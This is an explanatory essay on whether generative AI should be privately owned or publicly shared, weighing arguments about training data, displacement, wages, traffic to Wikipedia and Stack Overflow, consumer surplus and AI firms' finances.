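# Private firms or shared public models: who should own generative AI

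## The argument and the terms it uses

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or sound on request. Most of it runs on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on very broad data that can be used for many tasks, from summarising a contract to writing a program. The training data (the text, images, code and recordings from which the model learns) come from millions of people, most of whom made them for some other purpose and never dealt with an AI company. A few private firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, own the strongest models and sell access to them.

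Critics of private ownership argue that the models will take paid work from the people whose work went into them, that the owners will keep the money those people would have earned, and that the public should instead share models or build its own. Their opponents would leave the models in private hands, but they disagree about whether competition is enough or whether the public should also receive a share of the profits.

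The argument predates the products that made it popular. In the summer of 2021 someone at Anthropic, then a few months old, circulated a memo among its leaders that later became an exhibit in the copyright case Bartz v. Anthropic. According to the memo, as quoted in RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), large firms were training models on scattered human labour and concentrating the profits, while "in the long run making the human labor obsolete". The public debate began in 2022, when image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion reached ordinary users and ChatGPT followed in November. In March 2023 *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a national trust that would control training data and charge AI companies a royalty. Two months later the writer Naomi Klein published a Guardian essay, *AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'.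 But their makers are* (Klein, 2023). In a passage that the computer scientist Wadler (2023) quoted on a blog, she described the richest companies in history seizing the sum of human knowledge and "walling it off inside proprietary products". By June 2026 the complaint had led to a bill in the US Senate, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

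### How a model is made and sold

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect training data, much of it copied from across the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, typically guessing the next piece of a text. Whenever it guesses badly, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower examples and with people's ratings of its answers. Making a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a large part of it for compute, the computing hardware and time the work requires.

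Training a generative model produces a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without going back to the training data or the people who made it. The whole dispute depends on the fact that contributors supply the data at the start, but nothing in the process obliges anyone to go back to them afterward.

Running a finished model to answer a request is called inference, and each request uses compute. Firms keep the model's weights and sell inference, either through an app with a subscription or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests. API customers pay by the amount of text, counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chan and colleagues noted that in March 2023 OpenAI charged about 2 dollars for 750,000 words of ChatGPT output.

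The rest of the argument depends on how much of that revenue is profit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats the markup over the cost of inference as rent, which is income above what was needed to bring a product to market. This overstates the rent, because part of the markup has to pay for training. The paper acknowledges that investors are valuing the industry on the expectation of a lasting markup, which current profits do not yet show, and that the size of the markup depends on the market staying concentrated.

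### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually without the training data or the training method. A fully open model comes with its weights, code and a documented, accessible collection of training data. Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built, is one example.

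These are points on a longer scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven, starting with models that no outsider can use and including those that people can use only through an app. Openness also depends on the licence. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, but Meta's terms restrict what people may do with them, so most specialists do not count Llama as open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires open-source AI to come with the weights, the complete code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require developers to release data they cannot lawfully share.

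Openness and ownership are different things, but people on both sides confuse them. A private company can publish its weights, and a government could build a model and keep it closed. Downloadable weights are also not a usable service on their own. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call open weights "inert" until somebody supplies the hardware, the fine-tuning and an interface, which few people can afford to do. They add that a company can stop releasing its models at any time. However, it cannot recall the copies it has already released.

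### Commons, enclosure and non-rival goods

A commons is a resource that a community shares and governs by its own rules. Wikipedia fits this definition well. Chan and colleagues use "digital commons" much more loosely, to mean humanity's collective intellectual and cultural contributions in digital form, and their examples include Reddit and online news sites. But Reddit is a company, and most news articles are under copyright. So anyone who calls all the training data a commons has already assumed some of what they need to prove.

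Enclosure means turning a shared resource into one that an owner controls and charges for. The word comes from English landowners who fenced off fields that villagers had farmed or grazed together. The comparison is imperfect because the villagers lost the use of the fields, while text is non-rival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for another. An essay is still there after a model has trained on it. Huang and Siddarth point out in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* that a common-pool resource is, strictly speaking, rival.

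Critics can answer this in two ways. They can argue that the owner is restricting access to the model rather than the text, since the weights are also non-rival and could be shared at almost no cost. Or they can argue that the supply of new text will shrink. Chan and colleagues make both arguments. On the second, they argue that if people get answers from a chatbot, they stop visiting the sites where others used to post them, and those sites lose advertising revenue and contributors. Inference, however, is rival, because a chip that is answering one request is not free to answer another, so giving everyone the use of a model would cost much more than sharing its weights.

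### The chain of premises

With the terms in place, the argument for shared models comes down to five premises.

1. **The models are made from the public's work.** As a matter of fact this is hard to deny. What may fail is the step from "made from" to "owed to", because the firms also put in compute and engineering, and because any one person's contribution is tiny. See *Does the public's contribution give it a claim?*

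2. **A few firms own them.** This could stop being true if rivals or open-weight models catch up. See *Will capability stay in a few firms?*

3. **The models can do the same work more cheaply than the people who trained them.** A model may do only part of a job, or cheaper output may bring in more work. See *Are the people whose work trained the models losing work?*

4. **The gains go to the owners.** They might go to customers, if competition pushes prices down towards cost. This too belongs to *Will capability stay in a few firms?*

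5. **Shared models would be feasible and better.** They might turn out weaker or less safe, and public control might prove worse than private. See *Can shared models be good enough, used and safe?* and *Who would hold control, and what can be enacted?*

Each premise can fail while the others hold, and the conclusion changes depending on which one fails. If prices fall to cost but the models still replace writers, the writers have lost, but "for the owners' profit" is wrong, because the gains went to customers through lower prices. If hardly anyone loses work, contributors might still have a claim to payment, as a songwriter does when a film uses a song. Someone can also accept the entire complaint and reject public ownership as the remedy. The 2021 memo proposed that contributors hold equity in the model, and Chan and colleagues propose royalties.

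### A report that costs 50 dollars

Suppose a business needs a short market report. A writer charges 50 dollars for it, and a model can produce one just as good for 10. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) writes the saving from automating a task as *s = w − c*, the wage minus the cost of the AI, which is 40 dollars here. The question is who gets that 40 dollars.

| Who supplies the report | Price | Buyer saves | Seller keeps | Writer receives |
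|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | 50 | 0 | – | 50 |
| One firm with a monopoly on the model | 49 | 1 | 39 | 0 |
| Competing firms, or a public provider selling at cost | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The monopolist, with a 20-dollar charge paid over to the writer | 49 | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Competing firms, with the same charge | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The monopolist can charge 49 because the buyer's only alternative costs 50. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) similarly models a single AI platform that charges the most buyers will pay, so those who switch to AI gain nothing. Competition or a public provider gives almost the whole saving to the buyer. Ownership therefore determines who gets the saving, but displacement, the loss of paid work to a machine, happens under every owner in the table. The writer receives money only through the charge in the last two rows, which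 works whoever owns the model.

If the writer can spend the freed time on other work that pays $30, the $20 charge exactly covers the loss. If the writer finds no other work, the loss is $50, which is $10 more than the entire saving. So whether the winners could compensate the losers depends on what displaced people do next. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, are fairly optimistic. In their model, displaced workers move into other tasks at lower wages while total output rises, so taxes and transfers can leave every group of workers better off than before.

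The example leaves out training costs and the possibility that the writer would accept lower pay. The 10 dollars covers only inference, so competing firms would have to charge more to recover what they spent on training. If a public provider charged 10 dollars, taxpayers would have to cover its training costs. And if the writer would rather work for 30 dollars than not at all, the monopolist could charge only about 30, not 49. Similarly, in the theory presented in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025), the fees an AI monopolist can charge depend on what displaced workers could earn elsewhere.

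Displacement depends partly on ownership, because price affects how many buyers switch to AI. A second business whose writer charges only 30 would keep the writer if AI costs 49, but not if it costs 10. Jackson and Kanik get the same result for a whole economy, where a monopolist slows the adoption of AI and displaces fewer workers than competing firms would. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) conclude that an AI firm should price near cost if it cares about overall welfare, but temporarily above even the profit-maximising price if it cares most about stable jobs. A cheap public model would probably replace more writers, and sooner, so the case for it has to rest on what buyers gain, on who controls the technology, or on a transfer that comes with it, rather than on protecting writers.

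### Four positions

Opponents of private ownership think a model made from common work should be common property, so that nobody can charge 49. Defenders of private development under competition expect rival firms to push the price towards 10 without any change of owner. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review of the empirical evidence, finds limited support for policies that presume durable monopoly or widespread displacement. Supporters of private firms with shared proceeds would let companies build and sell the models but take part of the margin for the public through taxes, royalties or shares. Advocates of publicly built models want governments and non-profits to develop and run AI, which Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir call public AI in *Policy 101*. A country could combine these approaches, for instance by running a public model that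 keeps private prices near 10 and taxing sales of both public and private models to pay the writer.

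## The case against private ownership

Less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, Huang and Siddarth, of the Collective Intelligence Project, published one of the earliest full statements of the complaint. They argued that companies build generative models from shared resources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and open-source code, that the models "may degrade the 'digital commons' that they depend on", and that the companies have no process for returning the value they capture. They added that economic power will become concentrated if training stays expensive and the owners limit outside access.

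Huang and Siddarth also feared damage from the text that models add to the web. A model writes much faster than a person and its mistakes are often subtle, so the web fills with plausible text that nobody has checked. Developers then collect that text to train later models. Huang and Siddarth found a small precedent on Wikipedia, where the Scots content was badly wrong and bots had written most of the Cebuano articles, yet researchers trained on Wikipedia as if careful people had written all of it. They compared the long-run danger to the effect of nuclear weapons on radiocarbon dating, since the standard method cannot accurately date samples from after a certain time.

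Models have improved greatly since 2023 even though the web now holds far more machine-written text, presumably in part because developers filter the text they collect. Ordinary readers have no such filter, so machine-written text is more likely to harm them than to harm AI companies. But public ownership would not help readers much, because people can fill the web with bad text as easily with a free model as with a paid one.

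Ownership matters more to Huang and Siddarth's worry about sameness. If millions of people write with the help of a few models, their texts will grow more alike, and a small team at each developer will decide what the models refuse to discuss. Galactica, a model that Meta built for scientific writing, filtered out legitimate research on race and AIDS. Huang and Siddarth point out that a small team usually makes such choices even for models it later publishes. Shared ownership would therefore help only if more people took part in making the model.

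They wrote that researchers had studied very few of these risks, and none extensively, and that the spread of open-source models might ease the fear of concentration. They did not ask for state ownership. They wanted companies to disclose their data, fund outside auditors and contribute good data to the commons. They also wanted communities that supply data for fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) to own part of the result.

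### The paradox of reuse

Researchers have since measured one of these harms fairly well: a source good enough for other products to reuse may lose the visitors who maintain it. Huang and Siddarth and Chan and colleagues all worry about this. Huang and Siddarth call it the "paradox of reuse", a phrase from a 2017 study of Google and Wikipedia.

*Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) describes how Google traffic used to help Wikipedia. Editors wrote articles, Google sent readers to them, and some readers became editors or donated when they saw a fundraising banner. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, adds that editors keep going partly because they can see that people read their work. The Foundation has warned that "with fewer visits to Wikipedia, fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content"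 (404 Media, *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*).

Human visits are falling. In October 2025 the Foundation reported about 8% fewer human page views than in the same months of 2024, while Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion views by bots and other machines over the year. Tarkowski and Valdelli put the fall in human views at 11.7% for the first five months of 2026. May 2026 had 12.4 billion, the fewest of any month since the count began in 2015. Machines make up 35% of the traffic but 65% of the traffic that costs most to serve, so the Foundation has a growing bill and fewer potential donors.

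It is harder to say how much of the fall is due to AI. Google introduced AI Overviews, machine-written answers above the search links, in the US in May 2024 and in the European Union in 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used that gap to estimate the effect on Wikipedia. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, while the German and French editions have mostly European readers. The researchers matched about half a million English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions, and tracked visits from search engines from December 2023 to December 2024. Search visits to the editions moved together until May. Afterwards the English articles lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

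The effect on someone who saw a summary was probably larger, because most readers of English Wikipedia live outside the US and Google showed summaries for only some searches. But the comparison would also pick up anything else that affected English articles but not the German and French ones in those months. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google rejects referral counts as a measure and maintains that the summaries send people to useful pages. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that offers some support for that view, in which AI Overviews increased the number of comments and commenters on Reddit, possibly because the summaries link to it so often. So a source may gain or lose depending on how visible the summary makes it.

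These are counts of readers, but the paradox is about contributors. By Henner's figures, new registrations on Wikimedia's sites fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the volume of edits rose by 37%. ChatGPT came out six years into that period, so it cannot be the whole cause. Henner mainly blames a generation that scrolls instead of searching, and writes that "AI is an accelerant, not the fire". Henner also thinks the encyclopedia has never been better. Wikipedia has therefore lost readers, but the loss of content is still only a prediction.

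Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has declined much further. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), users posted 2.18 million questions in 2016, 1.34 million in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025. The July 2026 total of 1,442 is under 1% of the monthly peak, 207,204 in March 2014. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns against attributing the whole decline to AI, since it began before late 2022 and a moderators' strike disrupted the site in 2023. That is fair, but the decline sped up. Yearly questions fell by 39% in the six years to 2022 and by 92% in the next three, and it is hard to see what besides chatbots could have caused most of the later drop.

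For a while, chatbots seemed to be taking the routine questions and leaving people to ask the interesting ones. Neha Sharma and a co-author studied 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports their finding that questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9% after ChatGPT's release, or about 1,672 more each month. By July 2026, the whole site was receiving fewer than 1,672 questions a month. Sharma said of the models that "they're thinning the source that created them".

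A programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot in ten seconds is better off, but everyone else loses because the exchange stays in a private conversation instead of on a public page where the next person could find it. This is a better reply to the argument that text is non-rival than the comparison with fenced fields.

Stack Overflow is losing users to chatbots, but how much that matters depends on whether models still need people's answers. They may need them less now that they can read documentation and test code themselves. A public chatbot would draw users away just as quickly unless its operator sent readers or money back to the site, or published useful answers with its own users' consent. But a public operator would have less reason to hold on to readers than Google, which sells advertising inside AI Overviews.

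### What the companies return

Some sites built on contributors' work do receive money. Tarkowski and Valdelli record more than 10 million dollars in gifts from Google to the Wikimedia Foundation. Google then became the first paying customer of Wikimedia Enterprise, which since 2021 has sold companies a reliable feed of content that anyone may copy for free. Reddit earned 36 million dollars from data licences in one quarter, according to PPC Land.

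But Google made the gifts at its own discretion, and the licence fees go to the sites, not to the people who wrote the posts. When Stack Overflow sold its archive to AI developers, contributors complained, and the company cited a clause in its terms of service that made their posts its property. Furendal (2024) replies in the philosophical paper *Collective ownership of AI* that many contributors agreed to that clause before anyone could have known their posts would be used this way.

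Wikipedia's editors are in a different position, because they chose a licence that allows commercial reuse. Tarkowski and Valdelli, who want AI companies to give more back, admit that this is exactly the kind of broad reuse that open licences exist to permit. Contributors also gain as users, as Huang and Siddarth acknowledge. Whether any of this settles the debt is a matter for *Does the public's contribution give it a claim?*

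### Wages when machines take over tasks

Suppose every contributor received a fair fee. Critics would still have a distributive argument, because it concerns everyone who lives on wages, including people who never posted a word online. Economists often describe how an economy turns machines and work into output with this formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and now AI), L is labour, and a is the weight of the tasks that capital does. r measures how easily capital can replace labour. The two are perfect substitutes at r = 1, and production requires both when r is negative. If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more unit of labour would add to output, or (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1 − r).

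The table uses r = 0.5 and L = 1 throughout.

| Economy | K | a | Output | Wage | Labour share | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Four times the capital | 4 | 0.4 | 1.96 | 0.84 | 43% | 1.12 |
| Four times the capital, and AI takes over tasks | 4 | 0.8 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 11% | 2.88 |

In the middle row, output is (0.4 × 2 + 0.6)² = 1.96, where 2 is the square root of 4. Workers get a smaller share of a much larger total and end up better off, so a falling labour share alone does not show that anyone has lost. In the bottom row, output rises again, to (0.8 × 2 + 0.2)² = 3.24, but the wage falls to 0.36, well below its starting level.

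Extra machines raise the wage by making each worker more productive, but giving machines more tasks can lower it. With K = 4 the wage is 1 − a², so it falls below the original 0.60 once a passes about 0.63. More capital would raise it again, but at a = 0.8 it would take just over 12 units to return the wage to 0.60.

At that point, workers' incomes depend on how much capital they own. Those who own none are poorer than before, although the economy is more than three times as rich. If workers owned a twelfth of the capital, dividends of 0.24 would bring their income back to 0.60, and if they owned all of it, they would receive the economy's entire income of 3.24.

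The result depends heavily on r. If r is −1, machines and people complement each other, and quadrupling capital raises the labour share to 86%. Even after a rises to 0.8, the wage is 1.25, about twice its starting level. The value of r for AI is not settled, and it could change as AI models improve.

The example also leaves out new kinds of work. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, writes the net effect on employment as new jobs minus lost ones, counting both the jobs that disappear when firms fail and the jobs that surviving firms automate. Zeytoon-Nejad considers it plausible, perhaps even likely, from the record of earlier technologies that the new jobs will outnumber the lost ones. New tasks for people would bring a back down. A count of jobs does not tell us what they pay, however, and the formula shows wages falling with everyone still employed. (For what has happened to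 jobs so far, see *Are the people whose work trained the models losing work?*)

Even if the numbers in the bottom row are right, they are a weak argument for public models in particular. K includes chips, data centres, power stations and robots, and its owners earn their 2.88 under full competition. If a government gave away the weights of every model, most of that income would still go to whoever owned the hardware. Workers would gain as much from a tax of one twelfth on capital income, paid out to them, as from owning one twelfth of the capital. The distributive argument is therefore a good reason to spread the income from capital, but not a reason to choose any particular way of doing it.

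### Justice, democracy and bargaining power

Furendal asks whether philosophy can close that gap. Individual contributors have weak claims, since people who sell their own data through specialised companies mostly make 5 to 15 dollars a month. Furendal therefore treats the training data, which includes the work of people long dead, as a common inheritance that AI companies have enclosed. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that private ownership of land created a debt to everyone it shut out, and proposed paying each person a grant at the age of 21. By the same reasoning, AI companies would owe something to everyone, including people who have written nothing.

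A sceptic can still argue that text is non-rival, and compare the companies to someone who builds a hydroelectric plant in a stream, owns the electricity and leaves the water flowing for others. Furendal replies that the water will not stay clean, because the early companies collected human writing when it was abundant and cheap, and their models are now filling the web with their output and starving the sites that produced that writing. Stack Overflow's numbers support the claim about starved sites, but it is less clear whether latecomers are shut out (see *Will capability stay in a few firms?*). Furendal also concedes that the inheritance argument, even if it succeeds, establishes only a right to compensation, which a government could pay out of taxes.

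Furendal next argues that AI could weaken the welfare state, which governments fund largely by taxing wages. Workers replaced by machines pay no income tax and may claim benefits, and the machines pay no income tax either. Again, a tax on capital could cover the shortfall. Furendal prefers a public fund that holds shares in AI companies because many people see redistribution as taking what someone else earned, whereas a dividend goes to an owner. That may be right, but it is a claim about what voters will accept, which Furendal leaves as an empirical question.

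Arguments from democracy bear more directly on ownership. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that whatever justifies democracy in the state also justifies it in business. On that view, it isn't enough for voters to regulate AI companies from outside while a few executives decide what to build. But the argument also applies to carmakers and newspapers, and a liberal who wants to keep the state out of private business will reject it for all of them. Furendal thinks AI's importance makes the case more pressing.

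Furendal finds the argument from private power the most convincing. Very rich companies can lobby lawmakers and threaten to invest elsewhere, so governments drop some policies before anybody votes on them. Redistributing the profits would not end this influence, and the companies could use their influence to weaken any regulation. Furendal concludes that only a change of ownership would address the problem.

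The weak point is that a government has to be strong enough to take over these companies and yet too weak to regulate them. The best reply is probably about timing, since a government could take a stake now, before the companies grow too powerful to control. It could equally use that time to pass strict rules or break the companies up. Public ownership also moves the power to whoever runs the government, and Furendal accepts that a small political elite could abuse it. See *Who would hold control, and what can be enacted?*

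*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) applies the argument about power to workers. It calls generative AI firms "extractive institutions", meaning ones that concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. When AI supplies a skill cheaply, workers with that skill can no longer ask as much for it. They also have less leverage in a strike, which works only if the employer cannot get the work done another way. Investors do not lose income this way, because theirs comes from capital.

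Hazra and colleagues also accuse the firms of rent-seeking, which in economics means profiting from political favours at society's expense. The term fits lobbying and government subsidies, but not charging for a product people want.

They also suggest that replacing human labour could weaken the control people have over society through voting, spending and institutions' dependence on them. For instance, an official can refuse to carry out an order, and a government that relies on income tax has to keep its workers reasonably content. But losing a job does not by itself mean losing political influence, since politicians still court pensioners for their votes. The fear is justified only if AI replaces people so thoroughly that those in power need neither their taxes nor their cooperation, in which case elections might not protect them either.

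Public ownership would not give workers their old leverage back, since a public model displaces them too. They could get a dividend and a vote on how the public uses the system. Hazra and colleagues instead call for collective licensing with royalties and support for displaced workers. The vote would also be limited to people in the country that owns the model. Furendal notes that if the US nationalised its AI companies, Americans might gain some control, but most of the world's people would still have none, even though the economic effects would probably reach them too.

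## The case for private development under competition

Defenders of private development begin by arguing that users receive nearly all the value AI creates. Their argument depends on several AI companies continuing to compete for the same customers, not on the companies' generosity. In *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum, a think tank, used this reasoning against Sanders's bill. It warned that once government representatives sat on the boards, suppliers would win contracts through their relationship with the White House rather than by having the best product.

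### What users gain

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its buyers beyond what they pay. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a monthly surplus of $10, and someone who would pay up to $30 for the free version has a surplus of $30. Gross domestic product counts only the payment, so a free chatbot adds very little to it, however useful people find it.

To estimate the surplus from generative AI, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked people what they would accept to go without it. In March 2026 they surveyed 2,000 American adults who use the tools, and kept 1,908 of the responses. Each person answered a single yes-or-no question: would you give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, for one month starting tomorrow, in exchange for a certain sum? The researchers picked the sum at random from seven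 amounts between $1 and $500. They then fitted a curve to the answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α − β ln p))

Here p is the sum offered, and α and β are the values that make the curve fit best. Half of users would accept at p = e^(−α/β), so the median value was about $11.40 a month. To get the mean, the researchers added up the share of people who would refuse at each price from zero to $500, which gave $124.50. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year.

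The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates from a July 2026 survey that generative AI is worth $183 billion a year to its users, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Between March and July, the growth came from new users, while the value each user put on the tools fell slightly.

If every user valued the tools at the median, the total surplus would be only about $16 billion, so most of it belongs to a minority of enthusiasts. About 12% of people turned down even $500, and if we count each of them at $500, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 mean. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that some of these people might have held out for more, so the true total could be higher. But the choice was hypothetical, so people gave up no real money by refusing $500.

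There is also some evidence from behaviour. Blank, Schubert and Zhang studied households' web browsing and found large productivity gains from using generative AI at home, according to UCLA Anderson Review, though their data did not cover smartphones.

A 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), bears on ownership because it argues that "most of the benefit accrues to users rather than the companies". It put the 2024 consumer surplus at $97 billion and four leading firms' American revenue from generative AI at about $7 billion. Revenue has grown quickly since then. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although much of that came from businesses, whose gains the survey does not count.

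The economist William Nordhaus had found a similar split for earlier technologies. In a 2004 working paper he estimated that innovators in American business since the Second World War had kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Don Boudreaux, an economist who favours free markets, wrote in Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) that society pays "a paltry $2.20 for every $100 worth of welfare". Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion.

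The 2.2% comes from two other numbers. Nordhaus estimated that an innovator at first keeps about 7% of the gain, and that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year as rivals copy the idea or find a better one. So if an invention saves its users $100 a year, the inventor keeps about $7 in the first year and $2.30 five years later. In the 50-dollar report example, an innovator who kept 2.2% would get less than a dollar of the $40 saving, compared with the $39 the monopolist kept.

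The argument is weaker without strong competition, since past innovators kept little partly because rivals kept arriving. An innovator whose lead never faded would keep the original 7%, and one with no rivals could start with far more. AI might differ from the average postwar invention if only two or three firms can afford to train the best models. Those firms also sell model access to businesses that compete with their own apps, and *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of AI markets, examines the harm a supplier can do by giving such competitors worse service.

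AI firms face plenty of competition for now. Prices are falling, and open-weight models are close behind the leaders (see *Will capability stay in a few firms?*). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the average respondent used 2.6 AI products, and that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ measurably in how much they valued AI. They suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for most people, which would make it hard for any one firm to charge much.

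Even if competition lasts, the people who gain and the people who lose may be different. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed only users and asked only what the tools were worth to them. A translator who has lost half their clients to AI but uses a chatbot to write emails is therefore counted as a gain. The researchers say theirs is not a full welfare analysis because it leaves out what producers gain or lose. The median user's benefit is about $137 a year, which would replace little of a lost salary.

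The surplus is also a weaker argument for private ownership than it looks. The survey asked about losing every AI tool at once, so the answers measure the value of having AI at all. A free public chatbot of the same quality would create the same surplus. Defenders must therefore also argue that private firms will build better models, or build them sooner, than anyone else would. Their main reason for believing this is the amount of money private firms invest.

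### Who pays if it fails

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that this was 84% more than a year earlier and reports that the four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. AI is the main reason for the increase, though not all of the spending is for AI.

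These companies can mostly fund this spending from their other businesses, but it is starting to strain their finances. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. In the same week, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in market value in one day. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its earnings missed forecasts and investors feared that AI was hurting its search business.

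Firms that specialise in models have less to fall back on. The table gives operating results (revenue minus the cost of running the business). "Adjusted" results exclude some non-cash costs, such as paying staff in shares.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | loss of about $21 billion |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $10 billion | loss of $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
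| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | profit of $1.6 billion (adjusted) |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | loss of $0.6 billion; profit of about $2.5 billion (adjusted) |

The 2025 figures come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's total loss that year, including non-operating items, at about $38.5 billion. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), which notes that the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

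Anthropic's contracts make it less safe than its recent results suggest. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the firm's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year before, and that it took in more cash than it spent. It reported an $80 billion loss under standard accounting rules, but nearly all of that came from a change in the paper value of notes that convert into shares. However, Anthropic has also signed $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity and cannot cancel about 70% of them. It will owe roughly $441 billion even if demand falls short, which is more than six years of revenue at its current rate.

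The second argument is about risk, because nobody can know yet whether this spending will pay off. If the customers don't come, the losses fall on shareholders, who chose to take the risk. Investors paid a record $81.3 billion for newly listed Anthropic stock in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If a government had made the same bet, taxpayers would have paid for it whether or not they wanted to take the risk. Private investors can also back several approaches at once, while a government would probably choose one or two.

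This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that users get nearly all the value. Before the listing, Tully reported an expected valuation of up to $2 trillion. A company worth that much has to earn about $80 billion a year to give its owners a 4% return. If it kept only 2.2% of the value it created, like the innovators Nordhaus studied, it would have to create about $3.6 trillion of value every year, roughly a tenth of US economic output. So its investors either expect AI to be enormously valuable, expect the company to keep a much larger share of the value than past innovators did, or are mistaken.

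Investors who expect to capture much more than 2.2% of the value generative AI creates may well be mistaken. Nordhaus suggested excess optimism as one reason innovators work for so little. If investors are too optimistic, the public benefits at their expense, which is little reason to change who owns the technology. But if they are right, critics of private ownership have a better case than the history of innovation suggests.

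The risk may not be entirely private, either. If Anthropic could not pay its bills, its suppliers, including Microsoft and Amazon, would lose money too. Many pension funds hold shares in these companies, so savers would bear losses from an investment they never knowingly made. A government might also rescue a failing AI company if its collapse threatened the wider economy, leaving the public to cover losses after private investors had taken the gains. So far, though, shareholders have borne the losses.

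### Learning from a book leaves the book intact

Critics reply that the investors built on something that was not theirs. Defenders answer that ideas are non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. In 1813 Thomas Jefferson compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another: "he who lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me". A model that learns from a book does not use the book up, and the author can go on selling it.

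On this view, AI companies build on other people's work as everyone does, only on a larger scale. Novelists learn from other novels, and engineers use mathematics that others discovered. A company that hires a graduate profits from every textbook the graduate has read, and nobody thinks it owes the textbooks' authors a share of its profits. Anyone who thinks AI companies should pay for the work they build on has to explain why novelists, engineers and employers should not.

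If one more use of a text costs nobody anything, charging for it is economically wasteful because it deters some people who would have put the text to good use. A charge for training data might also protect the largest firms, since Google could pay it more easily than a new company or a university.

But these arguments concern works that already exist. Suppose a travel guide costs $20,000 a year to update and earns $30,000. If a chatbot trained on last year's edition answers the same questions and 40% of buyers stop buying, the guide earns only $18,000 and the publisher stops updating it. The old copies remain intact, consistent with the non-rivalry argument, but there are no new editions. A graduate who has read the guide does not have this effect, because one person cannot advise every traveller at once.

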